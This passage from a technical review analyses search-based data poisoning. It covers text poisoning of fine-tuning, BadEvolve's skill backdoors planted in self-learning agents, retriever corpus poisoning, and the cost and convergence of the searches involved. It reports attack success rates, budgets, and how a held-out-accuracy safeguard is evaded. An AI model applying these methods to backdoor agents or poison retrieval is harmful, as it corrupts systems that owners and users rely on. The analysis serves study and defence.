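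Another of their tests suggests that the one-step score is a rather poor guide to the damage done by full fine-tuning. They removed the penalty for changing the meaning, which widened the set of rewrites the search could choose from. If the search had been maximising the true damage, this could not have weakened the poison. But the poison did get weaker, with accuracy on the science questions rising from 42.7% to 73.0%, while the text drifted far from the original. The policy had presumably found rewrites that raise the loss after one step but do much less harm over a full fine-tuning run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalties may reduce this kind of reward hacking.

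In the main results, the victim and surrogate were the same model. Zhao and colleagues also tested eight other models, each on some of the datasets, for a total of 24 combinations. The protected text did the most damage in 19 combinations and tied for the most in one. Random tokens did more damage in three of the other four. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for Mistral-7B on reading comprehension to 46.9 for Qwen3-4B on programming.

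Some of these drops may have little to do with knowledge. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 scored 18.6% and GPT-OSS-20B 21.6% on four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Both are capable models, so they were probably giving answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. Clean fine-tuning taught them the expected format, among other things, and the protected text may have worked partly by preventing them from learning it.

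Zhao and colleagues found that protecting only 20% of the training data lowered accuracy about as much as protecting all of it. They fine-tuned on 1,000 questions, with clean questions from a similar dataset making up the other 80%, and accuracy was 40.8% on the science questions and 32.0% on the medical ones. Image-based protection typically needs to alter more than half of the training set. If text needs so much less, an attacker who controls a minority of someone else's data could use the same method. The protection largely survived paraphrasing, lower-casing and the removal of punctuation. Adversarial training weakened it most.

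### Agents that learn by taking notes

Some agents improve without changing the parameters of their language model. One component, the solver, works through a set of tasks. Another, the evolver, reads the record of that work and writes reusable instructions called skills, which the solver consults later. The inner part of the bilevel problem is therefore a program that writes text, so there is no training loss to differentiate. However, a complete run takes far less computation than fine-tuning a large model.

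In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a method named BadEvolve to attack agents that write their own skills. The attacker can only add tasks to the set the agent learns from. These tasks are meant to make the agent write a skill that acts as a backdoor, causing it to misbehave when a trigger appears in a later task.

The search tries to improve a single passage of text that all the poisoned tasks share. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes a revision. The attacker runs a surrogate agent on the poisoned task set, tests the resulting skills on 40 validation tasks, and either keeps the revision or rolls back to the previous version. The proposer also receives information about how far each attempt got. An attack can fail because the evolver never writes the rule down, the solver doesn't load the skill, the solver ignores the rule, or following the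 rule has no effect. Rejected revisions go into a log so that the proposer does not repeat them.

The budget is small in candidates and large in everything else. The starting version and five revisions make six candidates, and each one needs five complete runs of the surrogate agent because the outcome varies so much. On two of the three benchmarks, a run covers 40 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, then the 40 validation tasks with and without the trigger. If the agent attempts each task once, that comes to

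$$6 \times 5 \times (60 + 80) = 4{,}200$$

attempts, not counting the evolver's work.

Even with five runs, the scores are noisy. In one search that Lin and colleagues describe round by round, a version scored 79.5%. The proposer then suggested no change, so the attacker evaluated the same version again, and it scored 60.0%. The evolver wrote down the rule in four of the five runs the first time and in three the second. The attacker counts a change in the success rate as a real gain or loss only if it is at least 40 points. For smaller differences, it compares how far the attempts got.

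Lin and colleagues tested four agent frameworks, all running Kimi-K2.5, on spreadsheet tasks and two sets of questions about tables and documents. In these tests the backdoor made the agent add something to its output without making the answer wrong. The attack success rate averaged 79.6% and ranged from 59.3% to 100%, while accuracy without the trigger fell by 1.1 points on average. In a harder version, the backdoor had to make answers wrong. On table questions that the agent had answered correctly without the trigger, the backdoor caused wrong answers 80.0% of the time in one framework and 34.0% in another, both with the same model.

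A simplified search loop averaged 27.8%, below the 37.6% for TBA, an attack that follows a fixed, hand-designed recipe without searching. The loop had the same proposer and number of rounds as the full search, but lacked the stage-by-stage feedback, the rollback and the log. It accepted every revision and used the last one, so it could permanently lose a good candidate. An obvious intermediate baseline would keep the best-scoring version but have none of the other features. The closest test withheld the stage-by-stage feedback, and success dropped to zero in one of two settings.

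The final results are coarse because each is an average of three runs of the victim. If the victim tends either to absorb the rule or to miss it in each run, the averages will cluster around 0, 33, 67 and 100%, and many of the published averages do. In the transfer tests, success averaged 84.6% when the surrogate agent used other language models, slightly higher than with the victim's own model in the same settings, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. The surrogate always used the victim's framework, so an attacker who guesses the framework wrong might do much worse.

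The poisoning rate was also high. The agent learned from 20 poisoned tasks and 40 or 50 clean ones, so about 30% of the tasks were poisoned. The attack's success generally rose with the number of poisoned tasks.

Lin and colleagues leave testing dedicated defences to future work. The closest thing in their tests is a safeguard built into the SkillOpt framework, which accepts a new skill only if accuracy on held-out tasks does not fall. The attack still averaged 84% against it, as expected, because a backdoor is meant not to affect accuracy on ordinary tasks. The safeguard did block the rule in at least one run, apparently because the evolver had bundled it with other edits that lowered accuracy.

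### Documents that no model trains on

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. A retriever turns the question and the documents into embeddings and returns the documents closest to the question. A document planted by an attacker takes effect as soon as it enters the collection, because no model has to be trained on it. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, though by the definition used so far it is closer to evasion.

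The attack in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, uses a genetic algorithm to write passages that the retriever will return for many different questions. Let $\phi_Q(q)$ be the embedding of a question and $\phi_C(a)$ that of the planted passage. The average similarity to $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_Q(q_i)^\top \phi_C(a) = \bar\phi_Q^\top\, \phi_C(a)$$

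where $\bar\phi_Q$ is the average of the question embeddings. The attacker computes that average once. After that, an evaluation takes one pass of a short passage through the retriever and one comparison, however many questions there are. To plant 50 passages, the attacker sorts the questions into 50 clusters and writes one passage for each.

A search with a population of 100 over 200 generations needs about 20,000 evaluations per passage. These would take 20 seconds at a millisecond each, but more than two years if each required an hour of fine-tuning.

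Wang and colleagues compared their genetic search with HotFlip, which uses the retriever's gradient, and with Vec2Text, which trains a separate model to turn embeddings back into text. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of 50 planted passages appeared in the top 20 results. The last two columns give HotFlip's running time and peak memory as multiples of the genetic search's.

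| Collection | HotFlip | Vec2Text | Genetic | HotFlip time | HotFlip memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 9.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| NFCorpus (medical) | 71.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| FiQA (finance) | 25.2 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| SciDocs (science) | 14.3 | 26.5 | 20.3 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

HotFlip succeeded more often on three of the four collections, even though Wang and colleagues had cut it from 5,000 steps to 500 to save time. The full version might have done better. On NFCorpus, a single HotFlip passage reached 58.8% of questions, a larger share than 50 genetic passages did. If the time ratio also holds for single passages, it took about a sixth of the computation. On the other collections, the genetic search reached more questions in the same time by planting more passages.

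The SciDocs figures are uncertain. A second table, apparently for the same setting, gives 30.1% for the genetic search where the first gives 20.3%.

A good part of the genetic search's success depends on its starting passages. Wang and colleagues fill the first population with words that are distinctive in the collection by a standard word-count statistic. When they used random words instead, success on NFCorpus fell from 44.3% to 15.4%. As in the attack on clustering, a rule that guides the search matters a great deal. How much the evolution adds is unknown, because there is no result for the starting passages alone.

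The attack needs the retriever's embeddings and a sample of realistic questions, but no gradients. On NFCorpus, passages made for one retriever reached 44.3% with that retriever, but only 7.3% and 0.4% with two other neural retrievers. HotFlip's passages failed completely on both. Passages made for one collection hardly worked on any other, reaching 1.8% at best. Wang and colleagues tested no defence. The passages read as strings of unrelated words and were much less predictable under GPT-2 than Vec2Text's, so a filter for unnatural text would be a sensible first defence to test.

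### How common search is

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each, including the kind of trigger, the poisoning rate and the defences tested. It did not record how the attacker found the poison, so it can't be used to estimate how common search-based attacks are. It also excludes attacks on agents and other systems built around a language model, which would rule out BadEvolve.

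The attacks it describes mostly rely on poison that someone designed in advance, such as a rare word, an unusual sentence structure, a writing style or a substitution of synonyms. In several, a language model rewrites the text once, as instructed. A few optimise some part of the attack, including one that ranks the training samples by importance and poisons the most important ones. It reached a 90% attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.145%.

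Search may be uncommon because simple poison already works well. When the attacker chooses both the trigger and the label, success rates above 90% are so common that Fendley and colleagues treat them as the usual benchmark, and raising the poisoning rate soon adds little. A better trigger can add almost nothing, as with the colour shifts. Poisoning is harder when the attacker is restricted. The attack that needed a poisoning rate of 0.145% with false labels needed ten times as much when the labels had to be correct. The searches in *TextCloak* and BadEvolve were also restricted, since the first could not change the answers and the second could not write the skills. Simple methods did poorly against both targets.

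## Query costs and convergence compared

The searches described so far scored between six and 600,000 candidates, but one evaluation can take anything from two subtractions to a complete training run of an agent. The table compares how much compute the searches used. Its last column shows whether the researchers also ran a random search with equal compute and kept the best candidate it drew. The table omits the genetic attack on retrievers because no model trains on that attack's documents.

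| Attack | Search variables | Method | Evaluations | One evaluation | Victim queries | Guarantee | Random search at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Pixel Shortcut | One position and one of 8 colours per class | Grid | 81,920 | Mean and variance over a class's images | None | Best score on the grid | No |
| StatP | Features and response of each poisoned point | Sampling rule | None, as it compares no candidates | – | One prediction per point | None | No |
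| Flip | Which points to alter | Ranking | One per available point | Two subtractions and a comparison | None | Best by its own score | No |
| Zeroth-order min-max | 100 shifts, plus 100 model parameters | Estimated gradients | 600,000 | Loss on 100 samples at fixed parameters | All, unless a surrogate supplies the loss | Near a stationary point, if the loss is strongly convex | No |
| Genetic attack on clustering | Up to 376,320 pixel changes | Genetic | 110 | Clustering the whole dataset | 110 | Best mask, eventually | No |
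| Sonic | One change per feature of each altered sample | Genetic | 110 | Adding the altered samples to a surrogate clustering | None | None | No |
| Colour shift | 3 numbers | Swarm | 4,200 | 5 epochs of surrogate training | None | None | No |
| LFBA | 3 positions and 3 amounts | Random search, as printed | Unreported in the preprint | A few epochs of surrogate training | None | Best trigger, eventually | Is itself a random search |
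| LADDER | Positions and amounts of waves | Multi-objective evolution | About 210 | 20 epochs of surrogate training | None | None | No |
| LOKI | 15 activities for each of about 671 fake users | Q-learning | Unreported | Influence estimate on a simulator | None | None | No |
| NIPA | 75 to 8,865 links, plus labels | Q-learning | Unreported | Training a surrogate classifier | None | None | No |
| TextCloak | Wording of every question | Policy learning | Unreported | One training step of a surrogate | None | None | No |
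| BadEvolve | One shared passage | Revision by a language model | 6 candidates, 5 runs each | Complete learning run of a surrogate agent | None | None | No |

Searches score more candidates when each evaluation is quick. Three of the searches run the whole learning process for each candidate, but on learners that finish quickly: a clustering algorithm, a small graph classifier and an agent that takes notes. Most of the others train a surrogate briefly, hold its parameters fixed or use no model.

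The image triggers also have very few unknowns. The attacks on clusterings, graphs and text have far more, and most of them rely on a rule that makes good proposals likely. The genetic attack on clustering changes up to 376,320 pixel values with 110 queries, or about one score per 3,400 unknowns. That is far too few to identify which pixels matter, so the attack's success probably comes mostly from the rule that pushes every change towards the target cluster.

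Evolutionary poisoning is still a small field. The October survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 evolutionary attacks that alter the inputs of trained predictive models but only three that plant backdoors during training: LADDER, LFBA and GABAttack. LFBA, as printed, is random search. GABAttack uses a genetic algorithm to choose the values and locations of triggers against classifiers of network traffic. The list is incomplete, because the survey treats the poisoning of retrieval systems separately and leaves out the genetic attacks on clustering. But the imbalance is to be expected, since scoring a candidate takes one prediction when the model is already trained and some amount of training when the attack plants a backdoor.

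Dong and colleagues also find that studies of evolutionary attacks often change the representation, the fitness function and the budget all at once, which makes it hard to tell what evolution itself contributes. They call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box searches. Researchers can compare methods fairly by fixing the budget and seeing which scores best, or by fixing a target score and seeing which reaches it first. The published comparison of the swarm and the grid for colour shifts did neither. Dong and colleagues also want researchers to report the unit of cost, the total budget, the stopping rule and the number of independent runs. Four rows of the table lack even the number of evaluations.

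### Random search in the long run

Suppose that $d$ unknowns each run from 0 to 1, and the attacker wants a candidate within 0.1 of the best one in every coordinate. If the best candidate is not near an edge, a uniform draw succeeds with probability $0.2^d$, so it takes $5^d$ draws on average:

| Unknowns | Average number of draws |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 100 | $8 \times 10^{69}$ |

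Random search eventually converges to the best score if its draws cover the whole space and candidates close to the best one score nearly as well, because each draw then has a nonzero chance of landing near the best candidate. The score can otherwise have any number of peaks and jumps. The convergence guarantee is useful with three unknowns but has no practical value with 100.

The guarantee also covers only the space that the attacker samples from. LFBA samples only low-frequency waves, so it can at most find the best low-frequency trigger.

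Estimated gradients scale much better. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results that zeroth-order methods typically need more iterations than methods using true gradients, by a factor that grows like a low power of the number of unknowns. But zeroth-order methods converge towards a stationary point, which may be a poor solution. No method can avoid the exponential growth if the attacker wants the global optimum of an arbitrary score. If the score is the same everywhere except in one small cube, a failed candidate doesn't show where the cube is. A search can be faster only if scores elsewhere help locate the optimum.

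### Evolution that keeps its best candidate

The genetic attack on clustering is guaranteed to find the optimum eventually, as is any elitist search over a finite set of candidates if mutation can turn any candidate into any other. If each generation has probability at least $p > 0$ of reaching the optimum from any candidate, the chance of missing it for $t$ generations is at most $(1-p)^t$.

The number of generations the search needs depends almost entirely on the score. Suppose an attacker can flip any of 20 labels. The search holds one set of flips, changes each of the 20 choices with probability 1/20 in every generation, and keeps the new set unless it scores worse. Changing all 20 choices at once has probability $20^{-20}$, so the general upper bound is about $10^{26}$ generations.

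If every correct choice raises the score by the same amount, the search is fast. With $i$ wrong choices left, the chance of correcting one and leaving the rest alone is

$$i \times \frac{1}{20} \times \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{19} \approx 0.0189\, i$$

so the next improvement takes at most $53/i$ generations on average. Adding this up from $i = 20$ down to $i = 1$ gives 191 generations. Random search would need about a million draws, because there are $2^{20}$ possible sets.

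Now suppose that every flip lowers the score a little, but flipping all 20 labels gives the highest score. The search undoes its flips one by one. Once none are left, it can improve only by making all 20 in the same generation, which takes $10^{26}$ generations on average. Random search still needs about a million draws. Depending on the score, the same algorithm is thus about 5,500 times faster than random search or $10^{20}$ times slower. Real poisoning problems presumably lie in between. Some flips do damage only in combination, as with the classifier that takes a vote among three neighbours.

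The guarantee does not hold for a search that evolves both sides of a min-max problem against each other, because each side's scores change as the other evolves. Liu and colleagues note that such a search may oscillate without ever converging.

Simulated annealing can also find the global optimum eventually, but the usual proofs require the temperature to fall no faster than in proportion to $1/\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the temperature means squaring the number of steps, so a search that has taken a thousand steps would need a million in total. Practical schedules cool much faster and lose the guarantee.

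### A swarm that stops on a slope

A standard particle swarm can stop at a point that is not even a local optimum. Consider a particle with velocity $v$ on a score that rises steadily in its direction of travel. If its current position is both its personal best and the swarm best, both attraction terms in the update rule are zero. The next step is therefore $\omega v$, where $\omega$ is the inertia weight. This step improves the score, so the new position again becomes both bests, and the step after that is $\omega^2 v$. The total distance still to travel is

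$$\omega v + \omega^2 v + \omega^3 v + \dots = \frac{\omega v}{1 - \omega}$$

With $\omega = 0.1$ and $v = 0.09$, the particle travels another 0.01 and stops, although the score is still rising. With $\omega = 0.7$, it travels another 0.21.

Other particles can get it moving again, because they travel towards the best position and may overshoot to a better one. But the distances between particles usually shrink during the search. If all the particles gather at one point and their velocities fall to zero, every term in the rule is zero and the swarm never moves again, wherever that point is. Likewise, if all the particles share the same value in one coordinate and have no velocity in it, no later iteration can change that value.

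An attacker can fix this weakness by letting the best particle also try random points nearby. Adding an occasional draw from the whole space recovers the eventual guarantee of random search. The weakness may hardly matter for the colour shift, because the 200 random particles at the start already have an 80% chance of including one within 0.05 of the best shift in each of the three coordinates, if the best shift is at least 0.05 inside the starting range.

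### No free lunch

The example of the 20 labels is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods that never score the same candidate twice do equally well after any given number of evaluations, when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

An example with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each scores either 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. A searcher who tries A and then B fails to find a 1 only if both score 0, which happens in two of the eight. Another searcher might try A, then choose C if A scored 0 and B if A scored 1. This searcher fails only if A and C both score 0, which also happens in two of the eight. A's score doesn't help predict the others, because every combination of scores for B and C is equally common whether A scores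 0 or 1.

Some methods are still better at poisoning than others. Nearly all of the assignments in the average are noise, in which a candidate's score has no relation to its neighbours' scores. In poisoning, two almost identical colour shifts will usually have almost the same effect, so a search that looks near its successes has an advantage. Shuffling the scores at random among the shifts would remove that advantage.

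The theorem implies that a method's general reputation, or its success on other problems, doesn't prove that it suits a particular poisoning problem. The researcher has to show that the scores have a structure the method can use, or compare it with random search given the same resources. The theorem also counts only evaluations of new candidates, so repeat evaluations and the time spent choosing the next candidate have to be counted separately.

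### Scores that change from run to run

If a candidate's score varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $r$ independent retrainings has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}$$

so halving the error takes four times as many retrainings. Suppose two triggers have true attack success rates of 80% and 78%, and $\sigma$ is 4 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the attacker picks the worse trigger this often:

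| Retrainings per trigger | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of picking the worse trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 36% |
| 4 | 2 points | 24% |
| 16 | 1 point | 8% |
| 64 | 0.5 points | 0.2% |

Choosing among many candidates adds a bias. If 100 triggers are equally good and the attacker scores each once, the highest score will be about $2.5\sigma$ above the truth on average, or 10 points here. An elitist search then keeps that trigger until another scores higher. The attacker can avoid most of this bias by scoring all 100 once, then retraining 16 more times for each of the best ten. This takes 260 retrainings instead of the 1,600 needed to give every trigger 16, and the new scores don't include the first round's luck.

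BadEvolve's 40-point threshold for a real change shows how large the noise can be. If each run had a 70% chance of absorbing the planted rule completely and otherwise missed it, two five-run evaluations of the same candidate would differ by 40 points or more about 30% of the time. Even this cautious threshold would therefore count many false gains and losses as real.

Using the same seeds for every candidate can make comparisons more precise. If the errors in two candidates' scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the difference between the scores has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.75$, one retraining per candidate gives the same precision as four with independent seeds. Neural networks may gain less, because a small change in the data can alter the course of training even when the seed is the same.

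### Cheaper hypergradients

Meanwhile the computation that gradient-free search avoids has become cheaper. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, found a way to follow the hypergradient without inverting the Hessian. Let $F(x, w)$ be a loss that the attacker wants to lower, and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. Instead of training the model to the end, they adjust the poison $x$ and the parameters $w$ in turn to minimise

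$$F(x, w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x, w)\|^2$$

The second term penalises parameters at which training would not have stopped, and $\gamma$ grows as the attack goes on. When $w$ minimises this sum for a given $x$, the slope in $w$ is zero, so

$$\nabla_w F + \gamma\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = 0, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \gamma\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w F$$

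The gradient with respect to $x$ is $\nabla_x F + \gamma\,(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$. Substituting $-(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\nabla_w F$ for $\gamma\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$ gives the hypergradient, including its inverse Hessian, although the computation only multiplies the Hessian by a vector.

The penalty method also saves memory. For one digit image of 784 pixels, a network of 450,000 parameters and 100 training steps, differentiating forwards through training requires storing about 353 million numbers, and differentiating backwards with every step stored requires about 45 million. According to Mehra and Hamm's comparison, the penalty method needs space only in proportion to the pixels plus the parameters, which here is less than half a million. Solving iteratively for the inverse-Hessian product needs about the same.

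Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, work from March, approximate the inverse directly. KFAC stands for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, ignores the interactions between layers, and approximates the part that belongs to each layer by a Kronecker product $B \otimes A$. This is the large matrix made by multiplying every entry of $B$ by the whole of $A$. Here $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over the layer's inputs $a$. In the variant for the poisoning tests, $B$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the gradients $g$ at the layer's outputs. The inverse of $B \otimes A$ is $B^{-1} \otimes A^{-1}$, so for a vector arranged as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the layer's weights, the product with the inverse is simply

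$$B^{-1}\, V A^{-1}$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs has 500,000 weights, so its part of the Hessian has 250 billion entries. The matrices $A$ and $B$ together have 1.25 million entries.

In a test on linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 samples, KFAC had an error of 0.8%, compared with 7.8% for ten steps of conjugate gradient. This test favors KFAC because KFAC is exact for linear models with squared error, apart from sampling noise. With ten parameters, three steps of conjugate gradient were more accurate than KFAC.

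The poisoning tests are more informative. Liao and colleagues replaced the Hessian computation in Lu and colleagues' gradient attack with KFAC, at a poisoning rate of about 3%. They also tested BOME, a bilevel method that uses only first derivatives. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points averaged over five runs, and the time each attack took.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Original attack | With KFAC | BOME | Label flips |
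|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) | 1.52 |
| Small neural network, digits | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) | 0.17 |

With KFAC, the attack ran 2 to 3.5 times as fast and did roughly twice the damage. KFAC's curvature approximation is cruder, but the greater damage is less surprising given that the original attack also only approximates the inverse. The damage is still modest, and the victim network is weak, with 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

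At ten minutes per retraining, a gradient-free search could make only 37 evaluations in 6.2 hours. Poisoning 3% of CIFAR-10 means choosing 4.6 million pixel values across about 1,500 images, and 37 scores are useless for that. The case for gradients is therefore stronger for raw images than it was in 2017, but it remains weak for a colour shift, which has only three slopes to estimate.

In the same work, the bilevel attacks were beaten at protecting images from unauthorised training. The KFAC version took 3.8 hours and left ResNet-18 with 42.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Error-minimising noise, which uses gradients but does not solve the bilevel problem, took less than half an hour and left it with 32.71%. The one-pixel grid search took half a minute.

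Hypergradients need a training loss that can be differentiated, no matter how little compute the inverse takes. For neural networks, Liao and colleagues work without a true optimum and add a small constant to the curvature to make it invertible. These adjustments do not work for decision trees, linkage-based clustering or agents that write their own notes. To use hypergradients, an attacker who chooses between words or links must first relax the choices to continuous weights.

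### Limiting the attacker's feedback

An owner can make victim queries very slow by retraining rarely. A search that needs 110 queries, like the genetic attack on clustering, would take more than two years if the system retrains once a week, but less than five days if it retrains every hour. Failed candidates also accumulate in the training set. If each attempt adds samples equal to 0.1% of the clean data and the owner keeps them all, the attacker's samples make up about 10% of the training set after 110 attempts, which makes the attacker easier to notice.

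The owner can also degrade the feedback, for instance by publishing accuracy figures late or with added noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, an attacker who needs a precision of 1 point must make 16 queries instead of one, so 110 queries become 1,760, or about 34 years of weekly retraining. Adding noise works only if it is drawn anew after each retraining and the attacker has no other way to see the result. PoisonRec, for example, learns from page views, which a shop can hardly hide from its own sellers.

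Infrequent retraining is a problem for models that must keep up with changing threats. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of security products that learn from threat reports on platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can submit reports too. A detector that waited a month to retrain would miss a month of new malware. A safer compromise may be to retrain often but hold back new data from unfamiliar sources, so that attackers cannot quickly see the effect of their submissions. Limiting retraining would not affect StatP, which needs only predictions.

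Most of the attacks in the table make no victim queries at all. The attacker runs the search on a surrogate and submits only the final poison, so the owner sees one contribution and no failed attempts. Limiting feedback can still help by forcing an attacker to rely on a surrogate, because the poison then has to transfer to the victim. Transfer is a real obstacle for attacks on clustering, where the wrong surrogate can make the poison almost harmless, but colour shifts worked about equally well whichever surrogate the attacker used. To detect colour shifts, the owner has to find the poison in the data or its effects in the trained model, because there are no suspicious queries to count.
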